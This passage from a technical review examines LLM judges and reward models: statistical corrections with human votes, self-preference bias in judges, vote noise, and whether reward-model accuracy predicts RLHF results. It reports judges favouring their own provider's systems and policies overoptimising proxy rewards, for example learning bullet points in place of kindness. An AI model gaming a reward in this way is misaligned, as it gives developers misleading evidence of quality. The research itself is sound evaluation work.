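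where $s$ is a human score and $\tilde{s}$ the judge's. The first term is the judge's average, and the second is the correction. A refined version weights the judge's contribution by how useful it is, so that a bad judge does no harm.

If scores are 0 or 1 and the responses are a random sample, no unbiased method can make human votes go further than by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between human and judge scores on single responses. The two hypothetical judges now change places. The votes in the last column are the number needed for a 95% chance of putting A first, with unlimited judge verdicts.

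| | Accuracy | A's win rate, uncorrected | $\rho^2$ | Human votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | | | | 65 |
| First judge (even errors) | 60% | 52% | 0.04 | 62 |
| Second judge (biased) | 88% | 48% | 0.62 | 25 |

The second judge is useless for this comparison on its own, but very helpful when combined with human votes. The first judge hardly reduces the number of human votes needed. A response-level test is therefore also relevant to evaluation if the developer plans to correct the judge with human data.

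However, a judge with high accuracy may not reduce the number of votes needed. If 90% of a system's answers are correct, a judge that approves 90% of answers at random will agree with the truth 82% of the time and have no bias, but its verdicts carry no information about which answers are correct.

Dorner and colleagues prove that the factor is at most two when a judge agrees with the true scores no more often than the evaluated system succeeds at its task. For yes-or-no questions, this condition means that the judge is no more accurate than the system. It may hold when developers evaluate a new model with an older judge. On MMLU with simple right-or-wrong scores, the factor exceeded two only for judges much better than the evaluated system. On MT-Bench, where experts compared pairs of chatbot responses, the factor never reached two with GPT-4 as the judge.

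The limit doesn't apply where judging is much easier than doing the task. It also depends on how the judge's agreement compares with the system's score. In a head-to-head comparison, that score is a win rate, often near 50%, and a judge's agreement could easily be higher. But the judge may still not reduce the number of votes needed by much. If it matches two-thirds of the votes and its errors favor each system equally, it would reduce the votes needed to compare two equal systems by only about 11%.

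### Ranking without human votes

Without human data, one has to assume something about the judge's errors. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) examine the case where a judge makes the same kinds of errors at the same rates for every system.

With only two possible scores, good and bad, the ranking comes out right. Suppose a judge calls a share $t$ of good responses good and a share $f$ of bad ones. If a share $\pi$ of a system's responses are good, the judge approves

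$$f + (t - f)\,\pi$$

of them. As long as $t$ is larger than $f$, a system with more good responses gets more approvals, however inaccurate the judge is. This needs enough responses, but nobody needs to know $t$ or $f$.

The result fails with three or more possible scores. For example, suppose a judge gives system A's responses a 1 in 80% of cases and a 2 in the rest, for an average of 1.2. It gives system B's responses a 1 in 60% of cases and a 3 in the rest, for an average of 1.8. If the judge makes no errors, B is better. But if the judge scores 1s and 3s correctly and mistakes four out of five 2s for 1s, all of A's responses could deserve a 2. B's true average would still be 1.8, so A would be better. Both explanations fit the judge's scores exactly, so having it score more responses would not show which is true.

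Vossler and colleagues see this as support for the common advice to have judges give each response one of only two scores. The advice doesn't always hold, since the judges in JuStRank ranked systems best on average when they rated responses from 0 to 100 or chose among five labels. A two-level score also counts an excellent response the same as an adequate one.

They tested how much rankings change under different assumptions about judge quality. The rankings were stable on some datasets, such as GPQA (difficult science questions) and SummEval, but not on Omni-MATH (competition mathematics problems). Whether a judge's errors matter therefore depends on the task as well as the judge.

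The assumption of equal error rates is also doubtful. Judges may favour their own responses, and Li et al. (*Preference Leakage*, 2026) found that they also favour models related to them, a bias harder to detect than those previously reported. Vossler and colleagues prove that rankings on two-level scores can still be recovered if a judge treats only itself differently, given at least two judges and four systems. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a judge's error rates in the estimate and lets those rates differ between groups of responses.

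### Testing for cancellation on real votes

Han and Kim tested this more directly by comparing five judges on the same 4,000 battles. One of their preregistered hypotheses was the common claim that judges disagree with people about single responses but still rank systems much as people do. They predicted a median kappa below 0.6 and a median tau above 0.8. The median kappa was 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67, so the hypothesis failed.

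They also measured how many verdicts each judge needed to identify the system people preferred. For 23 pairs of systems in which people preferred one system at least 60% of the time, they repeatedly drew 25, 50 or 100 battles and checked whether the judge's verdicts favoured the same system as the full set of human votes. The table shows the smallest sample size at which the two agreed at least 95% of the time.

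| Source | 25 battles | 50 | 100 | Not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 15 pairs | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (same result for each) | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite often needed fewer verdicts to settle on the human choice than people needed votes. The other three judges failed to settle on it for many pairs. That alone doesn't prove bias, because a judge with 60% accuracy and even errors would also fail to settle with 100 battles.

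Luna's statistically significant mistakes are better evidence, and they clearly show that its errors didn't cancel. In 23 pairs where people significantly preferred one system, Luna had a significant preference in 14 and chose the wrong system in seven of those. If its errors had favored both systems equally, each pair would have had at most a 2.5% chance of a significant reversal, so fewer than one would be expected in all 23.

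Han and Kim note that tau can't show this by itself. With nine systems, each judge's tau was within the range that random errors could produce. So they also calculated how much each judge's scores for a provider's systems differed from people's scores. The table gives these differences in percentage points of win rate, along with where each provider's systems placed in the human ranking.

| Judge | Google (1, 4) | OpenAI (2, 3) | Alibaba (5) | Mistral (6) | Anthropic (7, 8, 9) | Tau |
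|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +15.5 | +12.5 | -6.2 | -10.5 | -11.0 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +12.6 | +9.9 | -3.2 | -6.6 | -10.4 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +9.1 | +0.2 | -16.9 | -15.4 | +7.2 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +8.1 | -1.9 | -19.0 | -15.9 | +10.1 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | -11.4 | -7.4 | -14.5 | -12.5 | +24.5 | 0.17 |

The two best judges are also biased. Flash-Lite has the strongest preference of the five judges for its own provider's systems, yet it ties for the highest tau. Its biases do little harm because they favor systems that people also ranked higher. Flash-Lite and Haiku overrate the providers of the top four systems and underrate the provider of the bottom three, which widens the existing gaps. Luna's preference for Anthropic's systems instead raises the three that people ranked last.

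A high tau may therefore depend on which systems are good. If Anthropic's systems had been the best of the nine, Flash-Lite's bias would have pushed its ranking away from the correct order. However, Flash-Lite may instead be decisive and overrate whichever systems people like, in which case its ranking would be more reliable for other sets of systems. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it covers only one set.

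Flash-Lite overrates Google's systems, but this may not be favouritism either, since it overrates OpenAI's almost as much. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, warn that researchers can mistake other effects for self-preference. They estimate that controlling for one of these effects could reduce the measurement error by 89.6%.

The comparison between judges also has limits. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet used a little reasoning, so Luna's poor result may reflect the setting as much as the model. Han and Kim dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some results, though they say the reason was logistical. They used only one prompt and excluded battles that voters had called a tie.

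### Averaging over several judges

In the study by Han and Kim, a majority vote of all five judges only partly cancelled the individual biases that don't cancel over many responses. The vote had a tau of 0.78, below the 0.89 of the two best judges.

Requiring two judges to agree had mixed results. On the 23 pairs with a significant human preference, Haiku and Flash-Lite each chose the right system in 22 and made the same mistake in the other, so requiring them to agree removed no errors. Requiring a second judge to agree with Luna removed most of Luna's mistakes. Seven of the eight remaining conclusions were correct, but the other 15 pairs had no conclusion. Without human votes, a developer couldn't tell which of these situations applied.

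Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, try to give better judges more weight without using human votes. They add a sensitivity $\gamma_k$ for each judge $k$ to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the judge prefers system $i$ to system $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_k(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

A judge with $\gamma_k$ near zero is almost guessing and has little influence on the result. In simulations where judges differed in $\gamma_k$, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model gave biased strength estimates. Its confidence intervals narrowed around these estimates as the data grew, so they contained the true values less often. The new model's 95% intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time.

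This corrects for differences in noise between judges, but the formula has no term for a judge that favours a particular system. If most judges overrate the same system, as most judges in JuStRank overrated Athene-70B, the shared bias will raise that system's estimated quality, and the model will give more weight to the judges that have the bias. Xu and colleagues caution that $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly a judge follows the estimated ranking and doesn't show that the judge is right.

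### Noise in the votes

So far we have treated the votes as correct, but people disagree about which response is better, and a battle on Chatbot Arena usually has only one vote. This disagreement limits a judge's accuracy, however good the judge is.

Suppose that in every battle three out of four people would prefer one response, and a perfect judge always picks that one. If accuracy is measured against a single voter per battle, that voter will be in the minority a quarter of the time, so the judge's measured accuracy is 75%. Two voters would agree with each other in only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of battles. A judge that picks the majority's choice in 90% of battles would have a measured accuracy of 70%, so it would appear five points worse than the perfect judge instead of ten.

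This noise does much less harm to a ranking of systems. If the majority prefers A's response in 70% of battles, A wins 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60% of the individual votes and 70% of the perfect judge's verdicts. Both rank A first, but a 95% chance of that result takes about 14 of the judge's comparisons or 65 votes. This could be why Haiku and Flash-Lite needed so few verdicts. The example also shows how strict the guarantee rule is, since the perfect judge has an error rate of 25% and fails the rule by a wide margin.

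*Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Han and Kim, September 2026), published by Arena, formerly LMArena, suggests that the ceiling on agreement between LLM judges and people may be low. Its main finding is that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026, and even when all twelve chose the same response, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

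If the twelve judges were right about what most people prefer, almost 40% of voters were in the minority in those battles, and no judge could have scored above 60.6% on them. But the judges may also share a taste that voters don't. In Han and Kim's data, three judges from different providers all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the battles where none of the three called a tie. If their disagreements were independent, this would have happened in only 3.5% of those battles. Noisy votes and shared bias would both have this effect, and one vote per battle isn't enough to tell them apart. Several votes on the same battles would show how often people agree, and therefore the highest accuracy a judge could reach.

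Noise can't fully explain the low accuracy of LLM judges, because a reward model does better. Arena trained one on millions of its own votes and reports that it predicts people's preferences 8 to 10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The votes must therefore contain patterns that those judges miss.

The same reward model is the best example of errors that cancel out. Arena uses it in AutoEval, which estimates a new model's Arena score before enough people have voted. The reward model compares the new model's responses with existing ones and gives each comparison a probability instead of a win or loss. This should reduce the exaggeration from always counting the majority's choice as a full win.

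To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to April 2026 and applied it to more than 40 models, all released later. AutoEval's correlation with the ranking from human votes was above 0.98. It ranked the better of two models higher more than 90% of the time when their scores differed by over 10 points, and every time when they differed by over 15. A 10-point difference corresponds to a win rate of only about 51.4%, and at that win rate the guarantee rule would require accuracy above 98.6%.

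These are the company's figures for its own product, and it doesn't report how many of the model pairs were that close. The reward model also has an advantage over a general LLM judge because it learned from votes on the same website that supplied the test. Arena says it has to keep updating the model because people's preferences change and the differences between new systems become subtler.

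## Whether accuracy predicts the result of training

Training uses a reward model's comparisons of single responses, so accuracy should predict the result better than the model's skill at ranking systems does. It did in the DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues, where accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with the result across nine reward models. Other researchers ran the same check with other methods and found correlations from almost zero to almost one.

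Wen and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Malik and colleagues all tested both best-of-N sampling and PPO. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, studied how well reward models match the preferences of individual users.

| Experiment | Reward models | Method | Measure of the result | Correlation with accuracy |
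|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-1,280 | Score from a stand-in for human preference | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Same | 0.64 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven benchmarks | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine benchmarks | Low |
| Kim and colleagues | 14 | Best-of-N, up to 1,024 | Overoptimisation (defined below) on mathematics problems | 0.18 to 0.97 |
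| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | LLM judge with the user's criteria | 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | Same | 0.37 |

The last two rows give Spearman correlations, and the others give Pearson correlations. All compare reward models with one another, so a high correlation means that more accurate reward models gave better results.

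### A test with known errors

Wen and colleagues gave their ten reward models known errors by flipping a different share of the labels in about 105,000 training pairs for each. Each in turn was the stand-in for human preference, with the other nine as proxies. All the reward models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as did the language model they optimised. For each proxy, they calculated how much of the possible improvement it delivered:

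$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

$J$ is a language model's average score from the stand-in. $\pi_0$ is the model before optimisation, $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ is the model after optimisation against the proxy, and $\pi_{\text{true}}$ is the model after optimisation against the stand-in. A value of 1 means that optimising against the proxy worked as well as optimising against the stand-in, and a negative value means that optimising against the proxy made the model worse.

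Wen and colleagues call the relationship with accuracy weak, which seems too harsh for correlations of 0.75 and 0.64. They were concerned that proxies with almost the same accuracy could give quite different results. They also ranked the nine proxies by their results and scored the position of the most accurate one, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for a proxy picked at random. Accuracy was therefore a useful guide, but the most accurate proxy often wasn't the best one.

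Their theory shows when accuracy would be enough. Suppose a proxy's score is the true score plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed. Optimisation then favours responses partly for their quality and partly for lucky noise, so only a share $d$ of the gain in proxy score is real. Wen and colleagues work out the link between $d$ and accuracy $a$ numerically, but it also has an exact form:

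$$d = \sin^2\!\big(180^\circ \times (a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

Under these assumptions, accuracy completely determines the result of training. About 10% of the gain is real when accuracy is 60%, half when it is 75%, and about 90% when it is 90%.

Not all the proxies in the experiment followed this curve. With one stand-in, the true score hardly fell however hard Wen and colleagues optimised. With another, it eventually fell for nearly every proxy, although some were about as accurate as those in the first case. Systematic errors are the likely cause, since optimisation can select for the kind of response that a proxy overrates.

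With five responses per prompt, Spearman correlation, Kendall's tau and accuracy predicted results about equally well. Calibration error predicted them poorly, with a correlation of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. This is evidence against Gehrmann's suggestion that benchmarks predict training badly because they ignore calibration, at least for reward models that differ mainly in label noise.

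### Best-of-N and PPO

The largest of these experiments found a wide gap between the two methods. Malik and colleagues used one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, which cover skills including mathematics, coding, factual questions and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest. The average quality of a reward model's selections had a correlation of 0.87 with its score on RewardBench 2. The large number of reward models makes the 95% interval narrow, about 0.82 to 0.91, but many of them are variants that Malik and colleagues trained themselves and so aren't fully independent.

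A high correlation is unsurprising here because most of RewardBench 2 requires a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four, which is a small version of best-of-16. Choosing among four responses also separates strong reward models more than choosing between two. If comparisons were independent, an accuracy of 80% on pairs would become 0.8³ = 51% against three wrong responses, and 90% would become 73%. Real errors aren't independent, but reward models do score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

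*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also combines pairwise comparisons with a best-of-N test, across more than 49 kinds of real-world use. It reports a positive correlation between scores on the benchmark and performance on alignment tasks.

Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with PPO using each of 17 reward models. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before training, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Low RewardBench 2 scores roughly predicted poor results. But reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models about as good as the DPO version, so a higher score within that range made almost no difference.

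Some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the language model. These reward models had started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas the language model being trained came from the Tulu line. Both lines descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model, so even a difference in later fine-tuning was enough to prevent improvement. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Changing the KL penalty didn't remove the gap.

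A fixed benchmark gives a reward model one score, whichever language model it is later used to train. If the reward model works well with one language model and fails with another, that score can't predict both results. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to one's own model line, instead of downloading the reward model. They also cite Razin and colleagues, who found that training depends on reward variance as well as accuracy. Reward variance is how much a reward model's scores differ among the responses that a language model gives to the same prompt.

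Lineage may matter less when the training responses are fixed in advance. In the DPO experiment, InternLM2-7B-Reward ranked third of nine although it was unrelated to the Llama model it helped to train.

The PPO comparison probably makes the reward models look more alike than they are, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from several training configurations for each one. If a language model improved early and then deteriorated, the deterioration doesn't affect the reported result. A developer who can test every checkpoint can avoid the deterioration in the same way, but one who trains for a fixed number of steps can't.

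Wen and colleagues found that the KL penalty changes how well accuracy predicts the result of PPO. The Spearman correlation between the two rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05, then fell to 0.63 at 0.10. They think a moderate penalty makes training more stable, while a large one stops the reward from rising and makes the result more random. But the most accurate proxy was less likely to produce the best language model as the penalty grew. The differences may be partly noise, since their main experiment, with the same reward models and no penalty, gave 0.61 instead of 0.48.

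### Overoptimisation and the choice of test responses

Overoptimisation happens when a language model's score from the reward model keeps rising while the true quality of its responses falls. Kim and colleagues studied it in mathematics, where the better response is the one with the correct answer. They used 14 public reward models, some of which score every step of a solution.

Their measure comes from best-of-N sampling. The more responses the reward model can choose from, the further the chosen ones move from what the language model would normally write. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is approximately

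$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is 5.93 for $N$ = 1,024. With $x = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, Kim and colleagues fit the reward at each distance with the curve $R(x) = x(\alpha - \beta x)$. If $\beta$ is positive, the curve rises until $x = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and then falls. They fit one curve $f$ for the true reward and another, $g$, for the proxy, and define the degree of overoptimisation as

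$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where $k$ is the greatest distance tested. A value of 0 means that the proxy matches the true reward all the way.

$\gamma$ predicted the results of both best-of-64 and PPO well. For PPO, it explained more than 70% of the variation in results ($r^2$ above 0.7), a correlation of at least 0.84 in size. Measuring $\gamma$ for one reward model takes more than 500,000 scored responses, so Kim and colleagues looked for an accuracy test that would predict $\gamma$ from fewer. They compared 16 versions that differed in their responses and in how they counted success.

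The table shows five of them, with MetaMATH-Mistral-7B as the language model. A reward model passes an item only if it scores every better response above every worse one. The last column is the square root of the published $r^2$.

| Better responses | Worse responses | r² with γ | Size of correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution written by a person | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.18 | 0.42 |
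| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Every row uses the same reward models. Changing only the responses turned accuracy from a nearly useless predictor into a nearly perfect one. Drawing a conclusion about accuracy in general from any of these experiments therefore requires knowing which kind of accuracy it measured.

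The first row concerns the design of RewardBench's mathematics section. People's solutions averaged 219 tokens (short pieces of text) because they left out steps, while the rewritten solutions averaged 407. A reward model could therefore lose points for preferring detailed working, or gain them for preferring short answers, whether or not it could recognise a mistake. This could also help explain why RewardBench scores did not predict the DPO results.

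Yet in Wen and colleagues' experiments, RewardBench responses gave the highest correlation for best-of-N. The labels probably explain the difference. Wen and colleagues ignored the original labels and used the stand-in reward model's scores to determine which response was better. If the stand-in and a proxy both scored longer responses higher, this didn't count as an error.

The same two studies test whether accuracy should be measured on a single system's responses when the goal is training. Wen and colleagues built test sets from single language models, including the one they later optimised. Responses from the optimised model predicted PPO results best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.65 against 0.61 for the original RewardBench responses, but predicted best-of-N results worst, at 0.64 against 0.75. The PPO difference is smaller than the variation between test sets, so this experiment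 gives little support for using a single system's responses.

Kim and colleagues found that accuracy predicted the result of training less well when all the worse responses came from one model than when they came from several. That doesn't quite contradict the advice, because the better responses in those tests came from a different source, so a reward model could succeed by recognising one model's style. When the better and worse responses both came from randomly chosen models, the source revealed little about which was better, and the same would be true if one model had written them all. The important thing may be that a response's style doesn't indicate whether it is right.

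How well accuracy predicts the result of training also seems to depend on the quality of the responses compared. Wen and colleagues ranked responses by their true score and measured accuracy on different parts of the ranking. Best-of-N results tracked accuracy at telling middling responses from poor ones, while PPO results tracked accuracy at telling the best responses from middling ones, perhaps because PPO pushes the language model further towards high scores. In that case, a benchmark that compares good answers with obvious failures would predict PPO results poorly.

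For best-of-N, accuracy on coding prompts best predicted results on coding, and accuracy on mathematics prompts best predicted results on mathematics. But for PPO, accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of only 0.15 with results on mathematics, lower than that of accuracy on any other category. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO, whereas best-of-N treats each prompt separately.

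Several of these studies found that tests predict optimisation results better when they use more responses per prompt. The earlier *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* found that a test comparing one correct solution with many wrong ones predicted these results strongly, whereas RewardBench predicted them weakly. Wen and colleagues found a smaller benefit: going from two responses to five raised the correlation only from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. When they simulated keeping the number of human comparisons fixed, more responses per prompt still helped for best-of-N but made no clear difference for PPO.

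The near-perfect correlations in the mathematics study call for some caution because Kim and colleagues compared 16 tests on only 14 reward models, and used the same problems for the tests and for $\gamma$. The test that correlated most strongly with $\gamma$ was also not the one that correlated most strongly with the results of PPO. One test with an $r^2$ of almost 0.9 for $\gamma$ had an $r^2$ of 0.74 for PPO, while another test exceeded 0.83 for PPO. Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmark builders should treat overoptimisation as a useful check, not as the target.

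### Similar accuracies and small samples

When reward models have nearly the same accuracy, accuracy can't explain much of the difference in their training results. Lai and colleagues start from such a case, in which RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, used as reward models, had accuracies within one percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. They used each to train Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but Qwen3-8B kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and collapsed with RRM-32B, a clear case of overoptimisation.

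They attribute this to RRM-32B often choosing the right response for a bad reason. In their illustration, someone is upset about a failed presentation, and a reward model prefers the kinder of two replies because that reply has bullet points. The language model could then learn to write bullet points instead of kinder replies.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair, or combined the annotators' comments where these existed. It then checked whether the reward model's explanation identified the same deciding factors. The fidelity score is the share of pairs where both the choice and the explanation are right. On HelpSteer3, one of the three benchmarks, RRM-32B chose correctly 74.7% of the time, but 59% of those choices had a wrong explanation, so its fidelity score was 30.6%. Qwen3-14B scored 44.5%.

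| Benchmark | Accuracy and training result | Fidelity score and training result |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| PPE human preference | 0.22 | 0.96 |

These correlations seem to come from seven reward models: RRM-32B, two Qwen3 models, and four that Lai and colleagues trained. Without RRM-32B, accuracy's correlation rises to between 0.65 and 0.81, while fidelity's falls to between 0.81 and 0.92 (calculated here from the published scores). Most of the gap between the two metrics therefore depends on the single run that collapsed. However, developers most need to foresee this kind of failure, and accuracy did not predict it.

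The figure for PPE's human preference set is especially interesting because Frick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 on the same set. The two results may be compatible. The standard deviation of accuracy was 3.0 percentage points among their nine reward models and 1.3 among these seven. If a correlation is $r$ over a wide range and the spread shrinks to a fraction $k$ of its former size, then with the same straight-line relationship and the same scatter around it, the new correlation is

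$$r' = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2k^2}}$$

With $r$ = 0.71 and $k$ = 0.44, this gives 0.41. The 95% interval around the observed 0.22 runs from -0.64 to 0.83, which includes 0.41. So the two experiments could have produced different correlations even if accuracy was equally informative in both.

The fidelity score also has an advantage in this comparison. Two of the seven reward models were trained to match reference explanations from Gemini 3 Pro, and one of these, based on Qwen3-14B, gave the best result. The high correlation therefore partly reflects the success of that training method, and an independent set of reward models would be a fairer test. The score can't be calculated for an ordinary reward model, which returns a number without an explanation.

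Ma and colleagues used even fewer reward models, three from the Skywork family and three from InternLM2. In each of their benchmark's 2,830 pairs, both responses are good in general, but only one meets a particular user's stated needs. They optimised a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and used an LLM judge to score its responses against each user's criteria.

The Spearman correlations between accuracy and the result of training are only 0.26 and 0.37, though the paper describes the link as strong. With six reward models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Two earlier personalised benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14, but a few changes of rank among six reward models could account for the difference.

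One reward model has a large effect on the correlation here too. InternLM2-1.8B was the least accurate of the six, at about 54%, but gave the second-best result with both methods. Without it, the correlation would be 0.70 for best-of-N and 0.90 for PPO. As in the DPO experiment, the most accurate reward model, here InternLM2-7B, gave the best result with both methods, but accuracy poorly predicted the order of the others.

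Ma and colleagues defend their rankings on the grounds that each accuracy comes from about a thousand pairs in each subject area. This makes the six accuracies precise, but it doesn't show that the relationship would hold for a seventh reward model. The PPO results are also unstable, so the correlation partly reflects which training runs happened to collapse. Without a KL penalty, two of the six runs ended below the untrained model on average, and InternLM2-20B's score fell to less than 0.01 in two of three subject areas.

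Wen and colleagues saw a similar effect in their synthetic setting. Accuracy predicted the result much less well when they varied the amount of data used to train the reward models than when they varied the size of the underlying model. They suggest that the reward models trained on different amounts of data were too similar in accuracy.

### Ranking policies instead of responses

In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. In RLHF, it is the language model being trained. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a reward model by how it ranks policies. This is a system-level test used for a training purpose, contrary to the usual advice.

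They object that training a policy and measuring its performance is expensive and confuses the quality of the reward model with the success of the training. Their method generates a series of policies, each guaranteed to be better than the one before, and checks how well the reward model's ranking of them agrees with the known order. This requires neither a training run against the reward model nor access to the true reward. In tests on grid worlds and continuous control tasks, the method evaluated reward models better than existing measures did.

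In PPE, Spearman correlation between rankings of systems had almost no relation to the training result, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the idea. PPE's 20 systems came from different developers, so a reward model could order them by differences in style or general ability that never arise in one training run. Wang and colleagues compare stages in the improvement of a policy, which is much closer to the comparisons a reward model has to make in training.

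Overoptimisation is a mistake in ranking policies, in which the reward model scores a later version of the language model above an earlier, better one. Testing the reward model on saved checkpoints from previous training runs could reveal this mistake directly, whereas accuracy on a fixed set of pairs may not.

It is unclear whether the method would work for language models. Wang and colleagues tested it only on much simpler tasks, and it requires knowing that each policy is better than the last. More training doesn't guarantee a better language model, so people would probably have to rank the checkpoints, at the usual cost. A reward model that ranks old checkpoints correctly could also fail on responses that first appear in a new training run.

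### An experiment that could settle it

These experiments differ in too many ways to show which score a developer should use. A decisive experiment would calculate all the competing scores for the same reward models and use each reward model in best-of-N, DPO and PPO. The scores should include accuracy on pairs from many systems, accuracy and Spearman correlation on the trained model's own responses, Spearman correlation between rankings of public systems, and the ranking of earlier checkpoints.

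About 40 reward models would be a reasonable minimum. With 40, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.83, far narrower than with nine. The reward models should come from many unrelated families and cover a wide range of accuracies, with enough of them close together at the top to test whether a difference of one or two points in accuracy predicts a difference in the result of training.

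The experiment would need at least two language models from different lines, each trained with reward models from both lines. This would show whether the lineage effect that Malik and colleagues found in PPO also occurs in DPO. All the language models trained in these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so at least one of the new models should be much larger.

Repeated runs are just as important. If two training runs with the same reward models give results that correlate at only 0.5, even a perfect measure of reward-model quality would have an expected correlation of about √0.5 = 0.71 with the results of a single run. Without repeats, a low correlation between accuracy and the results of PPO could mean that accuracy is a poor guide or that PPO's results vary a lot from run to run. People should judge the final responses without knowing which reward model was used in training,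 and the researchers should choose the main comparison before they see the votes.

Training two language models with 40 reward models, using both DPO and PPO and three runs of each combination, would take 480 runs. A smaller version could use one language model, with three runs for ten of the reward models and one for the rest, which would take 120 runs. It couldn't test the effect of lineage properly, but it would give a much firmer answer on accuracy and rank correlation than nine reward models can.
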